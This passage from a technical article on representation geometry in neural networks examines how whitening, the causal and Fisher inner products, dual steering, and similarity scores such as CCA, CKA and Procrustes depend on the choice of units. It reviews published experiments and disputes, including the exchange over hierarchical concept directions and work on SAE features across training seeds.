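A researcher who finds that two directions are close together, or that one component dominates, can test how much the finding depends on the choice of scale.

1. **Rescale.** Multiply each feature by a random factor between, say, one half and two, and repeat the analysis several times. For a residual stream, apply random rotations instead. If the result changes under a transformation that the weights could absorb, then it isn't a fact about what the model computes.

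2. **Whiten on two datasets.** Use one that resembles the data under study and one of general text, each with at least ten times as many samples as there are dimensions. Use Σ⁻¹ for displacements and Σ for readout vectors. If a regularised inverse is necessary, try values of ε that differ by a factor of a hundred. A finding that holds for only one dataset may still be true, but it is then a finding about that dataset.

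3. **Compare with random directions.** The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this baseline, which is between 0.014 and 0.018 for the three models tested there. But it assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is itself true only in one set of units. If one component has 99% of the variance, the differences between randomly chosen activations mostly have cosines near 1 or −1. A safer baseline is to shuffle the labels, for example "refusal" and "compliance", recompute the direction many times, and pass each result through the same whitening. It also helps to compute each direction separately from two random halves of the data. In the same study of steering vectors, the halves agreed with a cosine of at least 0.91 for most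 concepts, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for a few image vectors, and a direction that unstable can't support precise claims about angles.

4. **Report the change.** Give the raw, centred and whitened values together with the reference dataset, the number of samples, the number of dimensions and ε. For a set of tests, count how many effects stay, vanish, appear or reverse their sign.

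## Inner products defined by a model's outputs

Whitening takes its scale from the spread of activations over a dataset, so a direction that doesn't affect the output can count as much as one that determines it. An alternative is to measure a change in an activation by how much it changes the model's predictions. This is simplest at the end of a language model, where a single matrix turns the last activation into scores for every possible next token.

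### Scores and unembedding vectors

This matrix is called the unembedding. It contains a vector γ(y) for every token y in the vocabulary, and the score of y is the dot product λ·γ(y), where λ is the last activation. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = e^(λ·γ(y)) / Σ e^(λ·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The unembedding vectors are readout vectors, so replacing each γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every score unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product. They see no obvious reason why Euclidean cosines between unembedding vectors should reflect meaning.

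Real architectures allow less freedom than this. In LLaMA-2, λ comes after the gains of a final RMS normalisation, so the weights can absorb only a separate scale factor for each coordinate, which is still enough to change cosines. Gemma-2B uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so rescaling the unembedding would also rescale the residual stream. This leaves little freedom beyond rotations. Gemma-2B's Euclidean cosines are therefore not arbitrary, but they are less informative than LLaMA-2's.

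### The causal inner product

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on the meanings of concepts. They treat a concept as something one can change in isolation, and define it by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them independently. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The concepts English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

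Suppose all the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on point in one direction, γ_W. This direction works as a probe, because the denominators of the softmax cancel in

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

A good steering vector λ_W for the same concept should raise these log-odds without changing separable concepts. It therefore needs a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with γ_Z for every separable concept Z.

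A causal inner product, given by a matrix M, makes separable concepts W and Z orthogonal, so that γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0. The central theorem is that any such M converts the probe γ_W into the steering vector λ_W, with λ_W = Mγ_W up to scale. The proof uses the fact that Mγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with each γ_Z. If W and its separable concepts span the whole space, only one direction satisfies these conditions.

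Finding M directly would require thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary: learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If the columns of G are the directions of enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, each scaled to length one under M, the assumption implies

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

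where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and D is diagonal. The entries of D remain free. Park and colleagues set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and state that they have no principle for preferring this choice. The result is whitening with the vocabulary as the reference dataset, in which a rare word fragment counts as much as "the".

In a four-word vocabulary, for example, "king" could be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 2) and "reine" (2, 2). The male⇒female direction is then (1, 0) and the English⇒French direction is (1, 2). Their Euclidean cosine is 0.45, so adding (1, 0) to the activation would make the output both more female and more French. The covariance matrix of the four vectors has 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its inverse maps (1, 0) to (4, −2), which has a dot product of 4 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 2). Adding a positive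 multiple of (4, −2) therefore raises "queen" relative to "king" and "reine" relative to "roi", but doesn't change "roi" relative to "king".

For displacements of the activation, the matching inner product uses Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. Adding v to λ changes the score of y by v·γ(y), and vᵀCov(γ)v is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary. A displacement is long if it changes the scores of many words by widely different amounts. One that raises all scores equally has length zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

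### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional representations. To check whether each concept has a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the others and projected the missing pair onto it. For every concept except thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats"), the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did.

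Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles. The exceptions mostly formed groups, such as the verb concepts and the language pairs, whose members are often not separable anyway. The Euclidean inner product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2. Its clearest failure was frequent⇒infrequent, which had large Euclidean products with many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product failed to capture the concepts, while the causal one still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of Gemma's vectors is meaningful because the model also uses them as inputs. However, the origin cancels in differences between word vectors, so it can't directly explain cosines between concept directions.

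*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the cases where the Euclidean inner product works. It shows that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under that inner product, even though the training objective does not require it. The contrast with Gemma-2B suggests that one can't rely on this.

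Park and colleagues also converted the concept directions into steering vectors. After the prompt "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Adding 0.1 times the male⇒female vector made "Queen" the most likely, and adding 0.3 times the vector removed "king" from the top five. Over 15 prompts, the vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the log-odds of "King" over "king".

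Adding αλ_W changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by αλ_W·(γ(King) − γ(king)) whatever the prompt, so these prompts provide less evidence than they seem to. The second result repeats the finding that sex and capitalisation are nearly at right angles. The top-five lists are more informative, since they show what happens to the rest of the vocabulary.

Later work still uses this geometry. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to place contexts and words in a common space.

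### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the method to these attributes in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They used whitened unembedding vectors g(y), for which ordinary orthogonality matches orthogonality under the causal inner product. An ideal vector for an attribute should increase the probability of all words with that attribute without favouring some of them over others. The vector for "is an animal" therefore has the same dot product with every animal word, and one can shift the origin so that its dot product with all other words is zero. This gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction.

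If such vectors exist, a hierarchy implies right angles. Making the output more about animals should not make it more about mammals than birds, so

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)

and, by similar reasoning, ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal). Park and colleagues also prove that, if a model can give any mixture of probabilities to k exclusive categories, their vectors form a simplex: a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four.

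The researchers tested this mainly in Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector with 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each category contained at least 50 words. For each category, they fitted a direction on 70% of the words, choosing it so that the projections of these words were large and close to equal. They scaled the projections so that 1 meant full membership. The projections of the other 30% of the words averaged close to 1, and those of random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words fell to about 0, so the directions depend on real similarities between words.

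To test steering, the researchers added the normalised direction for plant⇒animal, which raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average. The log-odds of a reptile over a mammal changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs changed more than threefold. The researchers also measured this average on the same words they used to fit the directions. It supports a right angle between the categories' average vectors, but not the ideal in which steering leaves the odds between any two animals unchanged.

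### Emotions, nonsense and random matrices

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected that the same patterns occur where they should not. Using the original code, they replaced animals with emotions and found that words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, although they expected opposites to have negative values. They also made up five categories of unrelated objects, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and these produced right angles and simplices too. The animal categories still produced them when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding with a random matrix.

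Their explanation begins with a vocabulary that has no more tokens than dimensions, where whitening can put all the token vectors at right angles. Take six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length one. Call the first three "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and call token a a "lant", which makes lants a subcategory of bleggs. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

ℓ(blegg)·(ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

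The predicted right angle appears although the categories are meaningless.

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its tokens can't all be at right angles to each other. Golechha and colleagues argue that they come close, because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of around 1/√2,048, or 0.022. Whitening does produce cosines of about this size across the vocabulary as a whole. The average squared dot product between whitened token vectors is always about d, the number of dimensions, and their average squared length is also d. If the lengths are similar, the typical cosine must therefore be about 1/√d, whatever the model has learned. But this constrains only the average over all pairs, so a thousand animal words can still have high cosines with each other, because they make up a tiny fraction of the pairs in a vocabulary of 256,000.

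Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in thousands of dimensions almost any small set of vectors forms a simplex. The objection is correct for simplices because the shape alone provides almost no evidence about a model.

### The reply, and what survives it

In a public reply, Kiho Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version that included them. Park also noted that the plot of sadness and joy used only vectors for sadness and for all emotions, with no vector for joy. When the vectors for sadness and joy were both estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference ℓ(sadness) − ℓ(joy) was 0.68.

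The theory predicts a positive cosine, because joy and sadness share a component for emotion. They also need not be opposites in how a model uses the words, since some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The researchers made this argument to their critics by email. It leaves open whether the geometry suits steering. One can move along ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness) to favour joy and in the reverse direction to favour sadness, so steering "both ways" remains possible even if opposites are at right angles, contrary to the worry of Golechha and colleagues.

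The revised paper compares three versions of the test for a right angle between a parent category and the step from parent to child.

- With Gemma's vectors and the true parent, the cosine was close to 0.
- With a random category in place of the parent, it was far from 0.
- With shuffled vectors and the true parent, it was again close to 0.

Park takes the random parents as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the result. This is true, but the control is easy to pass. If w and r are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between w − r and r is −0.71, because r appears in both.

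The shuffled vectors are the more serious problem because they give a right angle despite having no meaning. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that the child's words are all among the parent's words, so the averages of the two sets are related by construction, as with the lants and the bleggs. To remove this effect, the researchers drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The cosine then moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 for the real ones.

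This control shows that the result doesn't hold for just any list of words, but also that the result is modest. For random vectors and a child with half of its parent's words, separate samples give an expected cosine of −0.24, because the samples contain partly different words and random vectors have nothing in common to make up for this. Real animal words do share something, so a vector fitted on some of them also works for the others. The right angle therefore mostly restates the earlier finding that held-out words project to about 1.

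Two findings still hold. Gemma's vocabulary contains directions for hundreds of WordNet categories that generalise to new words, and related categories have similar vectors. Sibling categories such as birds and mammals lost this similarity in the shuffled data. The right angles also depended on whitening, and disappeared when the vectors were only centred. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a question of which inner product makes the concepts orthogonal, which seems a better question than whether they are orthogonal in themselves.

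The surviving structure may simply reflect how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from these co-occurrence statistics. Words that are close in WordNet co-occur more often, which is enough for the leading principal components to separate broad branches first and finer ones later. The conference version reports the same pattern in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. On this account, the geometry is real but doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

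Both papers on the causal inner product also cover only the last layer and concepts that single tokens express. Golechha and colleagues point out that this excludes truthfulness and sycophancy, and that "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) avoids the single-token restriction by learning a map from a specific concept, such as Babe Ruth, at an earlier layer to its category at a later one.

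### Does the choice matter for concept vectors?

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) compares Euclidean and whitened geometry for concepts that have no word pairs. Its method, SAND, takes the differences v between activations for contrasting prompts, such as true and false answers, scales each to length one, and adds them up. The Euclidean version uses ordinary length, and the whitened version uses √(vᵀCov(γ)v), the correct length for displacements of the last activation.

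For truthfulness and utility, the two versions gave very similar directions in LLaMA-2 Chat models. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the unembedding matrix, whose singular values lie in a narrow range, so it stretches most directions by similar amounts. This agrees with the finding that Euclidean cosines work fairly well in LLaMA-2, but the similarity between the two versions may not hold for Gemma.

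The comparison also can't detect much of a difference. After conversion back to the original coordinates, both versions are sums of the same vectors,

v₁/‖v₁‖ + v₂/‖v₂‖ + …

and the geometry affects only the lengths in the denominators. If the differences already point in similar directions, changing their weights hardly moves the sum. A cosine between two different concepts could still change considerably. In addition, Cov(γ) describes the effect of the last activation on the scores, while the experiments also covered earlier layers, whose activations pass through further blocks first.

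The benchmark scores compare SAND with PCA as ways to find a truth direction, so they don't show which geometry is better. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly using the direction, averaged over models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | PCA | SAND |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.4 | 87.3 |
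| ARC-Challenge | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| RACE (7 billion only) | 45.9 | 49.9 |

### Measuring the change in the prediction

The causal inner product weights every token equally, although in most contexts nearly all tokens have negligible probability. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the earlier tests, which is that a steering vector can leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged while other words take probability from both. The paper proposes measuring distance by the change in the whole distribution over tokens.

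A standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Its gradient is the average unembedding vector under the model's current probabilities, written μ, and the divergence after a displacement v is

KL = A(λ + v) − A(λ) − μ·v

This is the gap between A and its straight-line approximation, so for small v it depends on the second derivative:

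KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv, with F = Σ P(y) (γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ

F, the Fisher information matrix, is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. If all tokens were equally likely, F would equal Cov(γ), so the estimated causal inner product is the Fisher geometry for a uniform next-token distribution.

In the four-word example, suppose the context is English and the model gives "king" and "queen" 50% each. F then has 0.25 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. The displacement (0, 1) adds two points to the scores of "roi" and "reine", but its length under F is zero because neither word has any probability. Its length under the causal inner product is 1.

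The inner product also depends on the model's confidence. If "queen" has probability p and "king" has the rest, the upper left entry is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 99%. The same displacement is about five times shorter at 99% because the prediction is harder to change, so no fixed inner product can describe both cases.

To extend the idea to an earlier layer, one follows the effect of a small change through the rest of the network. Let J be the Jacobian of the last activation λ with respect to an earlier activation h. A small displacement v of h moves λ by Jv, so the inner product at h is

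uᵀJᵀFJv

This is called the pullback of the Fisher metric. Suppose an equivalent version of the network uses Th instead of h and compensates in later weights. Displacements u and v become Tu and Tv, and J becomes JT⁻¹, so

(Tu)ᵀ(JT⁻¹)ᵀF(JT⁻¹)(Tv) = uᵀJᵀFJv

An inner product defined by a model's outputs stays the same under every function-preserving transformation, because it measures a change in an output that the original and transformed models share. Unlike whitening, it doesn't require estimating the covariance of the activations, so it has no minimum sample size.

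One drawback is that J and F depend on the input, so two directions can be at right angles for one prompt and nearly parallel for another. Averaging JᵀFJ over many prompts gives a single inner product that is still invariant, but it depends on the choice of prompts, as whitening does. The formula also covers only the next token. An early activation can affect much later tokens through attention, and accounting for this requires adding up its effects on the predictions of those tokens.

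### Steering with a probe

The Fisher matrix also provides a way to turn a probe into a steering vector. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues object to the common practice of adding the probe's weights β directly to an activation, because β is a readout vector and the activation needs a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, looks for the activation that reaches a given probe score with the least KL divergence from the original prediction. For a small step, this means minimising ½vᵀFv while holding β·v fixed, and the solution satisfies

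Fv = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step. This is the conversion by the causal inner product with F in place of Cov(γ). Because F changes along the way, the method takes many small steps and recomputes F at each one.

The equation often has no solution. In the English context above, the second coordinate of Fv is always zero, so no v produces the probe (1, 2) for English⇒French. The context gives French words no probability, so F contains no information about how to make them more likely. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, which pushes the activation towards less certain predictions until the words in question gain some probability. As with whitening, this addition makes the result depend on units again, especially when F is close to zero.

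Dual steering was tested on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, to measure how much steering disturbed everything except the target concept. In one example, the prompt ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to change the next verb to the third person. Adding the probe shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved the probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

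Across the concepts tested, both methods reached the target, and dual steering preserved the other probabilities better. One of the three measures of preservation was a KL divergence, close to what dual steering minimises. But dual steering also did better on the other two, which were the total probability of the relevant word pairs and the ranking of the remaining options.

Direct addition often worked well when the vector was a difference between average activations, which is already a displacement. Even then, it could disturb the ranking of other words more than dual steering did.

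The guarantee for dual steering assumes that the probe measures only the intended concept, which a probe trained on limited data may not do. Park and colleagues also steered only the activation that feeds the softmax, where F is easy to compute, and left the geometry of earlier layers, where most practical steering happens, to future work.

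## Comparing representations from different networks

Whitening and output-based inner products compare directions inside one network, but two separately trained networks have no common coordinates. The 17th entry of an activation in one network has no particular relation to the 17th entry in the other, and the activations may differ in length. Researchers therefore feed both networks the same inputs and compare the patterns their activations form across those inputs. The result depends on which differences between the patterns the chosen score leaves out.

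### CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Let X be the table of the first network's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column per coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the second network. For all the scores below, the analyst first subtracts the mean from each column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one readout vector in each network such that the two resulting scores correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the width of the narrower network. The average squared correlation is

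R²_CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p, with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries. Q_X is the whitened version of X, up to a constant, so CCA stays the same under every invertible linear map of either network. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the principal components that together explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and applies CCA to those. Since the components depend on the units, SVCCA can too.

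Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, starts from pairs of inputs. The table XXᵀ contains the dot product between every two inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, read as long vectors, and it simplifies to

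CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A rotation of either network leaves its dot products unchanged, and a common factor cancels.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the activations remain after the best rotation or reflection R:

min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

Here ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Analysts usually divide X and Y by their norms first, which removes each matrix's overall scale and keeps the squared distance between 0 and 2.

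For example, suppose two networks each store exactly the friendliness and length of a response, but one stores length in hundreds of words and the other in tens. With the covariance of 0.5 used earlier, CCA gives a perfect 1, CKA gives 0.80, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.33.

| Score | Common factor | Rotation | Separate factor for each coordinate | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
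| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Procrustes, after normalising | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |

Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score unchanged by rotations and changes of units is unchanged by every invertible linear map. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a change of units (a separate factor for each coordinate), followed by another rotation, if reflections count as rotations. Cain presents CCA and CKA together as ways to reduce the dependence on coordinates, but only CCA removes it.

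### The limit on full invariance

The main reason not to want full invariance is a short theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. Suppose the networks are as wide as the number of inputs, so that X and Y are square, and suppose both have full rank. Then A = X⁻¹Y is an invertible map with XA = Y. A score s that ignores all invertible maps must therefore satisfy

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for any third network Z. In other words, X and Y get the same score whatever they contain. For wider networks, one can add rows until the tables are square and repeat the argument. CCA then gives 1 for every pair, including a trained network and a random one. (Subtracting the mean uses up one dimension, so for centred data this already happens at a width of n − 1.)

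CCA degrades well before that point. If two networks are unrelated, each score read from one of them is a random direction in the (n − 1)-dimensional space of centred lists of n numbers. The second network, of width p, spans a p-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction p/(n − 1) of a random direction's squared length. Two unrelated networks of width 4,096 would therefore have an R²_CCA of about 0.41 on 10,000 inputs.

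For language models this is mostly a matter of collecting more text. Kornblith and colleagues also raise an objection that more data doesn't resolve. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, so scale seems to carry information. A fully invariant score ignores scale, so it rates a pair of networks that match only in their large components the same as a pair that match only in an equal number of small ones.

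They tested the scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, and 9.9% or 15.1% with SVCCA. In each pair, the first figure comes from averaging the correlations and the second from averaging their squares.

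That decisive result didn't carry over to transformers. On ten translation models and 75,804 tokens, CCA with squared correlations found the right layer 95.2% of the time in the residual stream, and linear CKA only 73.6%. CKA did better in one place, just after the learned gains that follow normalisation. Applying the gains raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%, while CCA stayed at 87.8% because rescaling coordinates doesn't affect it. The next weights could absorb those gains, so CKA was using a regularity in how training sets the scale. That regularity is real and consistent across runs, but it isn't part of the function the network computes.

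### How CKA can mislead

Write λ₁, λ₂, … for the variances of the first network's principal components. If one deletes some components and compares the result with the original, the formulas reduce to

CKA = √(sum of λ² over the kept components / sum of all λ²)

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√(sum of λ over the kept components / sum of all λ)

Suppose one component has 90% of the variance and a hundred others have 0.1% each. If all hundred are deleted, the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.9999, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.10. Small components barely affect CKA because its formula squares their variances.

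Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed what this can hide. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and at each step trained a linear probe to classify sentence sentiment. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

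| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance is 50%, so the layer had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance, and CKA still could not distinguish it from an ordinary retrained copy. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to correlations accounting for more of the activations, did best here but was too sensitive to the random seed. Its distance between the seventh layers of two models trained from different seeds was larger than its distance between that layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes the most consistent across their tests.

 

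When a single component accounts for most of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in the middle layers of many language models, CKA measures little else. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which moving the activation of a single input reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable.

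Copying features has a similar effect, because ten copies of a coordinate contribute as much to every dot product as one coordinate stretched by √10. CKA is only 0.20 if one network has ten copies of feature a and one of b, the other has one of a and ten of b, and the two features are uncorrelated with equal variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive the score to zero. Irrelevant noise can also do this, given enough inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a ceiling on the order of √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs, when strong, high-dimensional noise is added to one of two identical copies of a k-dimensional signal.

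With too few inputs, the error goes the other way, and CKA is high even for unrelated networks. If two such networks have width d and independent coordinates with equal variance, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for a width of 4,096 and 1,000 inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise or shuffling the inputs could even raise ordinary CKA, and uses a debiased version, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had proposed.

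Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a correction for chance that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the pairing between rows of X and Y, recompute the score many times, and count only the similarity above what shuffling produces. When a study reports the best match over all pairs of layers, they also take the maximum in each shuffled version, because deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. They used this to test the hypothesis that larger networks converge on a shared representation of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. Most of the convergence in CKA and similar global scores disappeared. Agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement on the distances between them did not.

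### Symmetries in the inputs

All of these scores assume that equivalent representations differ by a linear map. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that this assumption can fail when the inputs have a symmetry.

In the simplest example, four neurons encode an angle θ. Neuron i has activation ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ)), where the preferred angles θᵢ are 90 degrees apart and can start at any offset. With preferred angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inputs 0° and 90° produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0. Rotating all the preferred angles by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.5. A linear readout recovers the angle perfectly in both cases if it is rotated along with the preferred angles.

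CKA and Procrustes distance show a difference between the two versions because no rotation of the activations maps one to the other. CCA would also show a difference, because each ReLU switches on at a particular angle, and no linear combination of neurons that switch at one set of angles can reproduce neurons that switch at another.

More neurons reduce the problem if each still responds to half of the circle. For m neurons, where m is a multiple of four, the cosine then varies with the offset by (2/m) tan(π/m), which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.025 for sixteen. But training can undo this improvement. In some runs with 15 neurons, the neurons ended up sharing four directions, and in others a penalty on activity made all but four inactive.

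To test learned representations, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character and estimated each network's offset. CKA between two networks fell steeply as their offsets diverged (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the offset (0.03). An analyst who saw only the CKA scores could conclude that the networks had learned different solutions.

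They also gave rotated images to three pretrained vision models, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2. They compared each model's table of similarities with a copy shifted to a different starting angle, and CKA varied systematically with the shift. This is weaker evidence, because the shift leaves the function unchanged only for tasks that treat all angles alike. Recognising objects in photographs probably isn't such a task, since photographs are usually upright. For ResNet-18, the result shows that the score depends on the angle, but the angle may well affect what the model computes.

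### Sparse autoencoders from separate training runs

Rotation is nearly the only freedom the weights leave in a transformer's residual stream, so two training runs might arrive at rotated versions of the same features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) proposed that the feature spaces of different models are similar in this sense. McCann (2026) tested this idea in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, trained from different random seeds.

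McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and a negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean activation. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of models at each layer, and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

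The failure without alignment and the recovery with it are both large, and both appear again in a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters. It is less certain whether the individual features match. In the toy model, the SAE also reconstructed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, reaching an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only lined up the principal components could therefore produce most of the recovery.

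A better test is whether an SAE entry is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between an entry's activity in one model and in another was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after. Between 15% and 51% of entries had correlations above 0.5 after rotation, depending on the layer. So rotation recovers a good deal of the similarity between the models, but it is an overstatement to say they have the same features up to a rotation.

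McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and found that, without any rotation, at least 99% of decoder vectors in the intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. The average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders do not. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, which should also rotate the decoder vectors and leave a best cosine of only about 0.16 among 4,096 entries. The result is also surprising because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. One possible explanation is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same initial values and many decoder vectors barely moved during training. Repeating the comparison with different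 initial values would test this.

The boldest claim is that the rotation is a uniformly random one. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 Tr(R)

and a random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives a distance of √1,024 = 32 from the identity. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99, and their eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as evenly as one would expect by chance. But a matrix that simply moves every coordinate one place along has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues, and nothing about it is random. McCann separately ruled out permutations like this one, though not other structured rotations. There is also some reason to expect structure, because developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that treats each coordinate separately.

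Practical use requires only that the rotation works. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them between models, but the reported steering experiments used unrotated vectors, so they are better evidence that a correction is needed than that rotation succeeds. In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the account would be refuted if the fitted rotation failed to improve reconstruction for a pair of open models with at least ten billion parameters.

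## Dimensionless quantities and unit-invariant decompositions

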